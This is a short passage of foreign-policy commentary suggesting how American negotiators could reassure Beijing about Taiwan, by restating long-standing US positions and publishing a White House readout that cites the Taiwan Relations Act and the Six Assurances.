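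American negotiators will also need to reassure Beijing, and they can do some of that without hurting Taiwan. They can repeat that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence and opposes unilateral changes to the status quo by either side. Taipei already accepts both statements, so its supporters in Congress would have little to attack. The White House could also publish its own text of what the president said, mentioning the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, so that Taiwan would not have to rely on China's version.
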